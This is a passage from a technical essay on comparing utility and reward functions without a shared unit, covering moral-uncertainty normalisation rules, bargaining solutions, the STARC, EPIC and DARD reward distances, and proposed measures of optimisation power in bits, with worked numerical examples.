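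A rule must also specify which options to normalise over. A narrow version uses only the options available in each decision. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every narrow version of such a rule can produce cyclic choices, where someone picks one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Suppose someone has confidence 0.4 in theory R, 0.3 in S and 0.3 in T, which score options A, B and C as follows.

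| | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow rule stretches the gap between them to the same size on every theory, so only the confidence on each side affects the result. In pairwise choices, B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, which forms a cycle. A broad rule normalises once over all three options. It gives A, B and C totals in the ratio 0.9 to 1.0 to 1.1, with no cycle. It also allows a decision to have high stakes on one theory and low stakes on another, as when lying matters greatly to a Kantian but little to a utilitarian.

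Nobody can calculate a broad rule, because it requires knowing where an option lies among all the options one might ever face. MacAskill and colleagues accept this because they want a standard of right action rather than a procedure, but a machine needs a procedure. One of Armstrong's commenters suggested that variance would be the easiest statistic to estimate by sampling. This is true when utilities are evenly spread, but not when a theory has rare extremes. A sample of 50 options from the theory with 998 zeros would miss both extremes about 90% of the time and give an estimated variance of zero.

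Broad rules also cause problems when we learn new facts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the universe can hold a thousand times as many people as we thought. If we normalise total utilitarianism before finding out, we use an average stake about 11 times that of the small universe. The theory's stakes then fall to 0.09 times that average if the universe turns out to be small, and rise to 91 times the average if it turns out to be large. A commenter on the random-dictator rule pointed out that we would then devote almost none of our efforts to this theory in the first case and almost all of them in the second. In reply, Armstrong tentatively suggested normalising separately for each possible size, but did not claim that this solved the problem.

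A more basic objection to equal say is that only people can be treated unfairly. If a moral theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, representing it that way does the theory no wrong. MacAskill and colleagues report disagreeing among themselves about whether equal say is any guide to how theories really compare. The objection has less force when the scales belong to two people, since each has a claim to be heard. But equal say then gives someone with mild preferences as much influence as someone in desperate need.

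The random-dictator rule can give the more probable utility function too much influence, because it counts the probabilities twice. Suppose an agent gives U₁ a probability of 0.9 and U₂ a probability of 0.1, and the best option for each function scores 1 on that function and 0 on the other. Under the random dictator, U₁ has an expected value of 0.9 and so a divisor of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while U₂ has an expected value of 0.1 and a divisor of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The combined weights are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for U₁ and 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 for U₂, a ratio of 81 to 1 rather than the 9 to 1 of the probabilities. If the weights were 9 to 1, the agent would choose a compromise worth 0.9 on U₁ and 0.95 on U₂ over the best option for U₁, but at 81 to 1 it rejects the compromise. Armstrong noticed this double counting, found that the obvious repairs make the rule discontinuous, and was unsure how much the double counting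 matters.

### Dollars and willingness to pay

Utility scales can also be normalised using a good that has value on all of them. In the comments on Armstrong's first post, one reader proposed making an extra dollar worth the same on every utility function. Most real decisions concern small changes, and the value of a dollar reflects what a person could do now rather than a remote utopia or catastrophe. Armstrong replied that, for the same reason, two almost identical functions can receive very different weights.

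The proposal also works badly when a utility function barely depends on money. If a dollar adds only 0.001, the rule multiplies that function by 1,000, and it may then dominate every choice that doesn't involve money. The reader suggested replacing the dollar with a small fraction of everything one owns. He then found a worse flaw, which particularly affects moral uncertainty. Suppose utility on one theory rises with the logarithm of the dollars spent on its aims. An extra dollar adds about 0.01 at $100 and about 0.02 at $50, so cutting spending from $100 to $50 lowers the multiplier from 100 to 50. Spending less on the theory therefore reduces its weight, which is a reason to spend even less, until it receives nothing. The reader still thought the rule was sensible for a machine that is learning what one person values. When the rule is used to compare people, a familiar objection is that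 it counts a dollar equally for everyone, though a dollar means more to the poor than to the rich.

Armstrong later described most of the rules in terms of how much utility an agent would give up to replace one outcome with another. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), he divides the agent's utility function by that amount. For min–max, the agent gives up utility to take control from a nemesis who wants the exact opposite. For mean–max, it does so to take control from a random process. For mean difference, it does so to exchange the worse of two random outcomes for the better. Variance doesn't fit the pattern because it depends on squares.

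This makes the rules easier to compare, but it can't provide a common unit. The amount each agent would give up is measured in its own utility, and those are the units we were trying to relate. Treating the amount Ann would give up to defeat her nemesis as equal to the amount Bob would give up to defeat his is the same as applying the min–max rule.

### Bargaining

Two agents can also settle on an outcome without adding their utilities, provided they agree on what happens if they fail to settle. John Nash's solution multiplies the two agents' gains over this default and picks the outcome with the highest product. Changing the unit of one agent's utility multiplies every product by the same number, which leaves the chosen outcome unchanged, so the agents need no shared unit.

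Suppose U₁ and U₂ in the assistant's four-option example belong to two agents, and the fourth option is the default. If the agents choose the first option with probability p and the second otherwise, their gains are p and 1 − p. The product of these gains is highest at p = 1/2, so maximising it means tossing a coin. Under min–max, the coin toss had the same sum as choosing either option for certain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also selects the coin toss. It expresses each gain as a fraction of the most that agent could gain, and makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. A third solution, mutual worth, scales the gains in the same way and then adds them, so the coin toss ties with either option for certain, as it does under min–max.

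Armstrong calls the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions collective normalisations. Apart from ties, any outcome that can't be improved for everyone at once also maximises some weighted sum of the utilities, so a bargain implies weights that nobody chose. In the Nash solution, each agent's weight is the inverse of its gain. If we multiply U₂ by 10, its gain rises from 0.5 to 5 and its weight falls from 2 to 0.2.

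Bargaining requires a default outcome instead of a unit. If the default were the first option, the first agent would already have the most it could get, so any change would harm it and the outcome would stay the same. For two companies, or two AI systems acting for different owners, the default may simply be what each can do alone. Two hypotheses about one person's values have no such fallback, so somebody would have to invent one. An alternative from Armstrong's comments is to postpone the question by giving each theory a share of the resources now and leaving most of the negotiation to people who may understand aggregation better.

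### Does any of this discover a shared unit?

MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three purposes a normalisation rule could have. It could describe how the scales really compare. It could override a real comparison for the sake of fairness, for instance to stop someone with enormously strong preferences from getting their way in everything. Or it could provide a workable common scale where no real comparison exists. They leave the choice open, but the arguments for the rules favour the second and third purposes. Both equal-say arguments assume that influence should be equal and derive a unit from that assumption, so the unit can't be evidence that the scales were already equal.

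Several philosophers have looked for facts that would settle how two theories' scales compare, and *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys their proposals. Jacob Ross takes two possibilities that the theories don't dispute and uses the difference in value between them as a common unit. Christian Tarsney does something similar with a source of value that both theories recognise. But theories can appear to agree in more than one place. We could match total and average utilitarianism on worlds of one person or on worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, with opposite results. MacAskill has argued elsewhere that degrees of choice-worthiness are intrinsic properties like electric charge, whose amounts are real even though the coulomb is a conventional unit. However, instruments can measure charge, and nobody has proposed one for choice-worthiness.

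The most promising evidence for the exchange rate between theories would be a person's judgments about what to do while still uncertain which theory is right. Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, gives conditions under which such judgments fix that rate. Each theory's ranking and the person's overall ranking under uncertainty must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The overall ranking must also satisfy a Pareto condition that ties it to the theories' rankings. It then maximises expected value across the theories, on scales that are unique in the respects that matter. This result is close to Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of people.

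For example, suppose someone is equally confident in two theories and judges that an act which gains 1 on the first scale and loses 4 on the second is exactly as good as doing nothing. One unit on the first scale then equals four on the second. We can check this rate against the person's other judgements. If their confidence in the first theory rises to 80%, they should be willing to accept a loss of up to 16 on the second scale for the same gain, since 0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16. In *Uncertain Values* (2021), Riedener uses results of this kind to explain comparisons between theories as facts about which options are better than others.

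On a constructivist reading, careful deliberation produces those facts, and no comparison existed before it. The exchange rate of 4 is then a record of what the person will accept, like the 0.7 that lotteries gave to outcome B. It can't guide someone who doesn't already know what to accept, though it can expose inconsistent judgments and extend a few confident ones to cases where the person has none.

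Even a correct exchange rate between two scales might not settle what to do. MacAskill and colleagues describe a person who is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and puts their remaining credence in a theory on which one may lie only for a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The natural way to compare the theories is to assume that a life has the same value in both. The expected loss from a single lie is then 0.000001 × 10¹⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁴ lives, so the person must never lie, even to save a life. Someone who believed this comparison was correct could still normalise by variance to keep a theory they think is almost certainly false from determining all their decisions.

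## How can two reward functions be compared when their units are arbitrary?

Developers can measure the distance between two reward functions directly, even if the functions don't share a unit. This is useful when they want to know how far a trained reward model is from the reward function that people intended. Accuracy on a test set isn't enough, because an agent that optimises the learned reward will reach situations the test set didn't cover. Developers could also train an agent on the learned reward and score its behaviour on the intended one, but this is more complicated, takes a lot of computation, and mixes faults in the reward with faults in the training.

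### Why plain subtraction fails

The Euclidean (L2) distance between two lists of rewards can overstate or understate how much the reward functions differ, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. For example, R and 100·R rank all policies identically, but the distance between them is 99 times the size of R. The distance between 0.001·R and −0.001·R is only 0.002 times the size of R, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

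The same problem affects a safety result by Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. They ask whether an AI system that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. To define "similar", they use a distance between a state s₁ of the first environment and a state s₂ of the second:

d(s₁, s₂) = the largest value, over all actions, of c_R·|r₁ − r₂| + c_T·W.

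Here r₁ and r₂ are the immediate rewards, W is the distance between the states that follow, and the positive weights c_R and c_T add up to 1.

Suppose a system receives −1 for every step it keeps running and 0 once it has shut down, and a second system is identical except that running earns −10. Both do best by shutting down at once. If both keep running, they return to the same pair of states, so the distance between their running states satisfies d = 9c_R + c_T·d. Since c_R and c_T sum to 1, d = 9. By the same calculation, the first system's running state is only 1 away from the second system's shutdown state, so this measure treats running in the first environment as more like being shut down in the second than like running in it. The guarantee that Gunter and colleagues prove for near-optimal agents covers only environments less than 1 apart, so it doesn't apply here, even though only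 the unit has changed.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They suggest multiplying one reward function by h and the other by 1 − h, choosing h so that the two environments match as closely as possible. In the example, h = 10/11 brings the distance to 0. But the best h may be 0 or 1, which multiplies one of the reward functions by 0, so the two are not compared.

### Standardising before measuring

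Skalse and colleagues instead put each reward function into a standard form before comparing it. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling, the three changes described earlier. A distance should therefore ignore only these three changes. STARC ("standardised reward comparison") is a family of distances that does this in three steps.

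1. **Canonicalisation** removes shaping and redistribution. One way to do it is to fix any policy π, calculate the value V(s) of each state under π, and replace the reward for taking action a in state s with the expected value of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′), where S′ is the random next state. The new reward says how much the agent gains by taking a once and then following π, compared with following π throughout.
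2. **Normalisation** removes the scale, by dividing the result by a norm, which is a measure of its overall size.
3. **Measurement** takes the distance between the two standardised functions.

For example, suppose an agent in a hall can leave by the door, go through a side room, or take a lift that is equally likely to stop at street level or in the basement. The run ends when the agent leaves or the lift stops, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

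| Step | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave by the door | 5 | 50 |
| Enter the side room | 0 | 36 |
| Leave from the side room | 6 | 20 |
| Lift stops at street level | 8 | 30 |
| Lift stops in the basement | 0 | 50 |

The functions look unrelated. R₂ seems to favour the basement, and the L2 distance between the two columns is 80.6.

Let π be the policy of leaving at once, through the door from the hall or the exit from the side room. Under R₁, π has a value of 5 in the hall and 6 in the side room. The canonical reward is 5 − 5 = 0 for the door, 0 − 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 0.4 for entering the side room, and 4 − 5 = −1 for the lift, whose expected reward is 4. Under R₂, the values are 50 and 20, and the canonical rewards are 0 for the door, 36 − 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 4 for entering the side room, and 40 − 50 = −10 for the lift. Leaving from the side room has a canonical reward of 0 under both functions. The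 L2 norms of the canonical rewards are 1.077 for R₁ and 10.77 for R₂. Dividing by these norms gives 0.371 for entering the side room and −0.928 for the lift under both R₁ and R₂, so the distance between the two functions is 0.

A distance of 0 applies only to the environment in which we calculated it. If the lift becomes 90% likely to stop at street level, its canonical reward rises to 2.2 under R₁ and falls to −18 under R₂. The distance rises to 1.96, just below 2, which is the L2 distance between a standardised function and its negative.

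### From distance to regret

A distance is useful if a small value guarantees that little can go wrong. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under R₁, and J₂(π) its expected return under R₂. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever π₂ scores at least as well as π₁ on R₂,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the regret, which is what we lose on R₁ by moving from π₁ to a policy π₂ that scores at least as well under R₂. The bracket is the range between the best and worst policies on R₁. Dividing both sides by it gives the regret as a fraction of that range. Multiplying R₁ by 10 multiplies both the regret and the range by 10, so the unit cancels.

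For the original lift, a learned function R₃ might have canonical rewards of 0 for the door, −0.5 for the side room and −1 for the lift. On R₃, the side room is exactly as good as a coin toss between the door and the lift, so an agent guided by R₃ might switch from the side room to the coin toss. On R₁, the side room scores 0.4 and the coin toss −0.5, so the switch loses 0.9, or 64% of R₁'s range of 1.4. No other switch that keeps or raises the R₃ reward loses more on R₁.

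Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound. The argument is short if we normalise each function by its range, so that its best and worst policies score 1 apart. Let d be the largest difference between the two standardised functions on any single step. Over a whole run, their returns can differ by at most d(1 + γ + γ² + …) = d/(1 − γ), so switching functions changes any policy's score by at most this much. Suppose π₂ scores at least as well as π₁ on the second function. Since both scores can change by up to d/(1 − γ), π₂ can score at most 2d/(1 − γ) below π₁ on the first function. The regret is therefore at most 2d/(1 − γ) of the range.

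This guarantee can be weak. Regret can never exceed the range, so the bound is informative only if d is below 0.05 when γ = 0.9, or below 0.005 when γ = 0.99. The distance between R₁ and R₃ is 0.79, so the bound allows a loss of almost 16 times the range, although the true maximum is 0.64 times the range.

STARC distances are also complete, which means that they give a lower bound of the same form. For some constant L greater than 0, there are always two policies such that using R₂ to choose between them loses at least L · d(R₁, R₂) of the range on R₁. So when the distance is large, following R₂ can lose a large share of that range, up to the constant.

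### Agreement up to constant factors

Any two distances d₁ and d₂ that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, so they assign 0 to exactly the same pairs of reward functions. The worst regret, as a fraction of the range, is at least L₁·d₁ and at most U₂·d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the two distances gives the opposite bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions.

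After normalizing two reward functions, a developer can compare them and bound the loss from mistaking one for the other, without knowing what a point of reward is worth in either. The same method works for utility functions over single outcomes. If we set the utility of one chosen outcome to 0 and divide by the norm, exactly one utility function represents each set of preferences over lotteries.

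But even with agreement up to constant factors, the choice of norm still matters. Let R₄ be a second learned function, with canonical rewards of 0 for the door, 1 for the side room and −0.5 for the lift. The L1 norm adds up absolute values, and the L∞ norm takes the largest absolute value.

| Norm used for both steps | Distance from R₁ to R₃ | Distance from R₁ to R₄ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
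| L2 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| L∞ | 0.90 | 0.60 |

R₃ is closer to R₁ by the L1 norm, and R₄ is closer by the other two norms. The worst regret is 64% for R₃ and 38% for R₄, so the L1 ranking is wrong here. Reporting that two reward functions are "0.7 apart" therefore means little unless the report names the norm and the environment.

### EPIC and DARD

Two earlier distances also standardise the reward functions before comparing them. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed one of them, EPIC, in 2020. It removes shaping by averaging rewards over a fixed distribution of states and actions, then calculates √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two results. Rescaling a reward function doesn't change the correlation, so this distance doesn't depend on the units either. EPIC can't remove redistribution because it doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities.

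Skalse and colleagues show that this can hide a complete disagreement. Suppose we add to both R₁ and its negative a reward of 1,000 when the lift stops at street level and −1,000 when it stops in the basement. The two stops are equally likely, so the addition changes no policy's expected return, and the functions still rank all policies in opposite orders. But almost all the variation in each function now comes from the part they share, so their correlation is close to 1 and their EPIC distance is close to 0.

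EPIC also has a regret bound in which the unit cancels, but it measures the loss relative to the L2 norm of R₁ instead of its range. In this example the norm is over 1,000 and the range is 1.4, so even the largest possible loss would be far below the bound.

EPIC's independence from the environment can be an advantage. It assigns a positive distance to R₁ and R₂, which is a useful warning if nobody knows how the lift will behave in the agent's environment. However, it also assigns a positive distance to some functions that rank policies identically in every environment. Suppose two functions reward only one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent stays where it is and 0.1 if it moves to a certain other state, and the second gives 0.1 and 1. Whatever the transition probabilities, the expected reward for that action is either positive under both functions or zero under both, so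 their rankings always match. Skalse and colleagues suggest using the transitions of the environment the agent will face, and note that sampling them is enough.

Blake Wulfe and colleagues introduced DARD in 2022 to take transition probabilities into account. It still doesn't remove redistribution, and they gave no regret bound. DARD distance can also depend on rewards for transitions that never happen. In one counterexample, an agent moves through three states in a fixed cycle whatever it does and always receives a reward of 0. Two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance, although all policies do equally well under each function.

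### How well do the distances track regret?

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of combining the three steps on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, in random environments with 32 states and four actions. For each pair, they measured the regret under one function from following the policy that was optimal for the other. With the L2 norm throughout, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the canonicalisation described above. With the L1 norm, STARC reached 0.873.

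Removing the scale mattered far more than the choice between these methods. Canonicalising the rewards but skipping the division cut the correlation for the L1 distance from 0.873 to 0.149. The drop is partly due to the test's design, because most of the random rewards were multiplied by a number between 0 and 10, which handicaps any distance sensitive to scale. This handicap is realistic, since learned rewards also have arbitrary scales.

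The choice of norm affected the correlation even among theoretically equivalent distances. Across the normalised STARC versions, it ranged from 0.707 to 0.873. The highest correlation overall, 0.876, came from a version that did not remove redistribution but weighted each transition by its probability.

In larger environments, distances between rewards must be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be poor. Skalse and colleagues simulated a robot arm reaching for a target and compared the original reward with several others. The estimated distance was 0.90 for a version that differed only by shaping (the true distance is 0) and 1.71 for the exact negative (the true distance is 2). Rewards with a second target (1.26) and with random weights (1.38) fell in between, so the order was as expected, but a developer who saw only the 0.90 would not have guessed that the two rewards were equivalent.

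### What dividing by the range discards

Like min–max normalisation, normalised regret has the weakness that a policy nobody would follow can stretch the range. On R₁, taking the lift instead of the side room has a regret of 1.4, which is the entire range. If the agent could also set fire to the building, for a return of −994.6, the same mistake would have a regret of only 0.14% of the range.

Dividing by the norm also removes the difference between weak and strong preferences. A constant reward function has a canonical form of 0, which STARC leaves unchanged because it can't divide by a norm of zero. But if the rewards vary by even a billionth in a way that affects returns, normalisation scales that variation up. With the L2 norm, the function is then at a distance of 1 from a constant one, just like a function whose rewards vary by thousands. The distances measured for a reward model that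 has learned almost nothing could therefore depend on its rounding errors.

Most importantly, the fraction doesn't measure how much is at stake. Suppose one developer finds that using a learned reward could lose 5% of the range in a parcel service, where the worst policy delivers everything a day late. Another developer finds the same 5% in a hospital, where the worst policy kills patients. To decide which reward to repair first, someone has to compare the two ranges, and that requires the shared unit that normalisation avoided.

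## Can capability be measured in bits against a utility function?

Several researchers have tried to measure capability in bits, a unit that doesn't depend on any particular reward function. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Oldenziel ask whether optimisation could be measured on one scale across many contexts, as information theory measures messages of every kind in bits. If so, 20 bits of skill at chess and 20 bits of skill at logistics would be equal amounts, whatever the unit of utility in either.

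### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the first such measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ask how likely it is that an outcome at least as good as the actual one, x, would have come about without any optimisation:

optimisation power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

The probabilities P are called the default distribution. If an agent achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, the default probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, so the optimisation power is 2 bits. A result at least as good as one achieved by default only one time in a million corresponds to about 20 bits.

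The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it needs no unit of utility. Replacing every utility with its cube, or with any other increasing function of it, doesn't change the number of bits. The measure also has a true zero. The worst outcome scores zero bits, because an outcome at least as good as it is certain to occur.

But this measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and an agent achieves the middle one. It scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, whether the utilities are 0, 9 and 10 or 0, 1 and 10. When the result of an action is uncertain, we average the bits over its possible outcomes, and this can favour the worse action. If the utilities are 0, 3 and 4, an action that always gives the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes has an expected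 utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. Even doing nothing, which leaves the default unchanged, scores 0.72 bits, more than the action with the highest expected utility.

### What the bits depend on

Yudkowsky allows the default to be a count of outcomes, which makes the score depend on how finely we describe them. If we replace the worst of the eight outcomes with 100 variants of it, the second-best outcome becomes second best of 107, and the score for achieving it rises from 2 bits to 5.7. Using probabilities avoids this, because the variants split the original outcome's probability between them.

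Someone still has to supply the probabilities. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same agent with the same preferences scores differently in the two places. The commenter argued that working out the right default distribution is nearly the whole problem. Suppose a friend drives us to an airport through a city we don't know. We expect the friend to know the way, so the default has to leave out the friend's skill while keeping everything else we know about the city. For example, we might imagine a driver who turns at random at every junction. To construct this default, we must already have decided which part of the world is the agent.

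Yudkowsky treats the bits as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be if no optimiser were present. One reader of his post objected that a surprising outcome isn't always evidence of an optimiser. If every optimiser we might meet achieves at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though it would happen only once in 1,024 times without one.

Other readers wanted the measure to account for effort. The best of 1,000 random attempts scores 10.8 bits on average and the best of a million scores 20.8, since each doubling of the number of attempts adds about one bit. A designer who gets such a result on the first try scores the same as a program that tried everything. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not the difficulty of finding it by a particular search method, since a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another.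 This is a reasonable choice, but it means that the bits alone do not describe the agent that produced the result.

### Utility as the length of a code

The obvious fix is to include utilities in the formula. MacDermott and Oldenziel first tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome. They calculated the share of the default's expected utility, above that minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and took minus the logarithm of that share. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, but the measure doesn't do what they wanted, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total. The middle of three outcomes therefore always has a share of 1 and scores 0 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst.

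The score also depends on outcomes that cannot happen. With utilities of 0, 1 and 10, the best outcome scores 0.14 bits. Adding an impossible fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises that score to 1.58 bits. As the added outcome's utility falls, the score approaches Yudkowsky's, which is 1.58 bits here, although MacDermott and Oldenziel, whose formula this is, say that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low.

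John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) brings in bits by a different route. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable events and long ones to improbable events, using −log₂ q(x) bits for an event x with probability q(x). Wentworth chooses q so that outcomes with high utility have short descriptions:

log₂ q(x) = α·u(x) + β,

where α is any positive number and β makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This β is not an inverse temperature.) Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome. An agent that wants a house acts so as to make the world cheap to describe in a code that expects houses.

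Take the outcomes A, B and C from the first calibration, with utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1. If the scale factor α is 1, their descriptions take 2.21, 1.51 and 1.21 bits. If α is 10, they take 10.17, 3.17 and 0.17 bits. Moving from A to C saves 1 bit or 10 bits, depending on α. Wentworth acknowledges that each utility function has a family of codes, one for each scale factor. MacDermott and Oldenziel conclude that the conversion is exact but doesn't measure optimisation, because the bits an action saves are the expected utility it gains, in whatever unit we chose. Doubling the utilities doubles the bits saved. The saving from A to B is 0.7 of the saving from A to C in both codes, but we already knew that ratio from the lotteries.

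The choice of α also affects the interpretation Wentworth hoped to gain. He splits the expected description length into the outcome's entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is, and its KL divergence from q. He says that when the entropy is fixed, the agent is making the world look like q. When the entropy can change, which option looks more like q can depend on the unit. Suppose the agent must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. It prefers B whether α is 1 or 10. But when α is 1, the divergence is 1.51 bits for B and 0.71 bits for the lottery, so the lottery looks more like q. When α is 10, the divergences are 3.17 and 4.17 bits, so B looks more like q.

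### Six conditions and what they leave

Later in 2023, MacDermott and Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure and showed that they couldn't have all of it. Their measure takes three inputs: the default distribution p, the distribution a that results from the agent's action, and a utility function u. They listed these conditions:

1. Continuity: small changes to the inputs change the score only slightly.
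2. Invariance: replacing u with any positive affine transformation of it leaves the score the same. (They count changes of unit and changes of zero as two conditions, and I to VI below would follow their count.)

3. No change, no score: if the action leaves expected utility where it was, the score is 0.
4. Strict monotonicity: an action with a higher expected utility has a higher score.
5. Convex-linearity: if an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score is the average of the two scores, and likewise for other odds.

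Splitting the second item in two gives six conditions. An informal seventh is that the measure should be interesting and not weird, and in particular that it shouldn't merely restate expected utility.

The first six conditions rule out exactly that hope. By convex-linearity, the score of any action is an average of scores f(x) for achieving each outcome x for certain, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. By strict monotonicity and continuity, ranking actions by their average f gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, f is then a positive affine transformation of u. The requirement that an unchanged expected utility scores 0 settles its zero point. What remains is

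score = (expected utility after the action − expected utility by default) / s,

where s is positive and scales with u, so that the unit cancels. It may depend on u and on the default, but not on the action.

Choosing s is the problem of normalisation again. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 0 and 1, and an action raises the probability of the better one from 50% to 90%. If s is the range of utilities, the score is 0.4. If s is the standard deviation under the default, the score is 0.8. Neither score is in bits. Alex Altair had earlier suggested, in effect, dividing the gain by the size of the default's expected utility, which also gives 0.8 here. But his method requires a utility scale with a meaningful zero, since adding 10 to both utilities cuts the score to 0.04.

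MacDermott and Oldenziel call the result moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets all six conditions. It isn't conclusive, since some subtle choice of s might still prove useful. One reader questioned strict monotonicity, asking why a menial job should require more optimisation than an armed robbery just because it would earn more for someone who wants money. The reply was that we may want to count only useful optimisation, not everything that is hard to do.

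### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. His measure starts from the KL divergence between distributions as a neutral account of how much an action disturbs the world. An agent's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility:

score = the smallest D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ with at least the expected utility of a.

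An agent that changes the world drastically for a small gain in expected utility gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have produced that gain. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance needed to get back to a distribution as good as the default.

With two outcomes, the calculation is short. If the default is 50/50 and the action makes the better outcome 90% likely, the nearest distribution that does as well is the action's own. The score is

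0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits.

The utilities don't appear because only their order matters when there are two outcomes, but with three the sizes of the gaps between them also affect the score. For example, an action might always give the middle one of three outcomes that are equally likely by default. If the utilities are 0, 9 and 10, the distribution that needs the fewest bits to reach an expected utility of 9 has probabilities of 1/15, 1/3 and 3/5, and the score is 0.49 bits. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 10, the action is worse than the default and the score is −0.51 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.58 bits in both cases. Multiplying the utilities by 100 changes neither of Garrabrant's scores, because his definition uses only how expected utility ranks the distributions.

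The table uses MacDermott and Oldenziel's count of six conditions.

| Condition | Yudkowsky | Altair | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Continuity | No | Yes | Yes |
| II. Unaffected by the unit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| III. Unaffected by the zero | Yes | No | Yes |
| IV. No change, no score | No | Yes | Yes |
| V. Strict monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| VI. Convex-linearity | Yes | Yes | No |

Without convex-linearity, a single outcome has no score of its own. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the action worth 0.74 bits or do nothing. The better outcome is then 70% likely, which scores 0.13 bits rather than 0.37, the average of the two options' scores. Scores also rise steeply as success approaches certainty. Making the better outcome 99% likely scores 2.3 bits, and making it certain scores infinitely many bits, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives certain success at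 this task 1 bit.

That infinity comes from the order of the two distributions in the divergence. If we used D(p′‖p) instead, the 90% action would score 0.53 bits and certainty would score 1 bit. Both orders meet the requirement to measure disturbance neutrally, so choosing bits as the unit doesn't determine how large an achievement is. The score depends at least as much on the default. If the better outcome was only 10% likely by default, raising it to 90% scores 2.5 bits by Garrabrant's original formula. If it was already 90% likely, the same final probability scores 0.

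### Universal intelligence

The measures so far score one result on one utility function. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted to score an agent across every task it might face. Their measure, set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum over all environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, relative to a chosen reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

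Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure is a weighted sum of rewards, not a number of bits, so the unit of reward matters. They fix the unit by a convention that total reward in any environment must lie between 0 and 1. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a post on LessWrong, questions whether total future reward should have to be bounded. The convention caps rewards but, unlike min–max normalisation, doesn't stretch them to fill the range. An environment in which the best agent earns only 0.001 more than the worst therefore satisfies it, but contributes almost nothing to the differences between agents' scores.

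Suppose there were only two environments, with weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Agent P earns 0.4 in the first and 0.9 in the second, and agent Q earns 0.6 in both. P scores 0.2 + 0.225 = 0.425 and Q scores 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, so Q counts as more intelligent. If we halve all rewards in the first environment, the scores become 0.325 and 0.3, and P counts as more intelligent, although neither agent's behaviour has changed. Halving the rewards has the same effect as making the environment one bit more complex. Defenders of the measure can reply that the full sum already includes versions of each environment with every computable scale of reward. But the weights of those versions depend on how many bits the reference machine needs to express each scale, so the choice of machine fixes the unit.

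The choice of reference machine has a large effect because the complexity is an exponent. Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but a difference of 100 bits can multiply an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the measure is "entirely subjective" for this reason. On some machines, AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest score, behaves very badly. For example, it may repeat one action forever because its prior makes every alternative look likely to lead to an inescapable hell.

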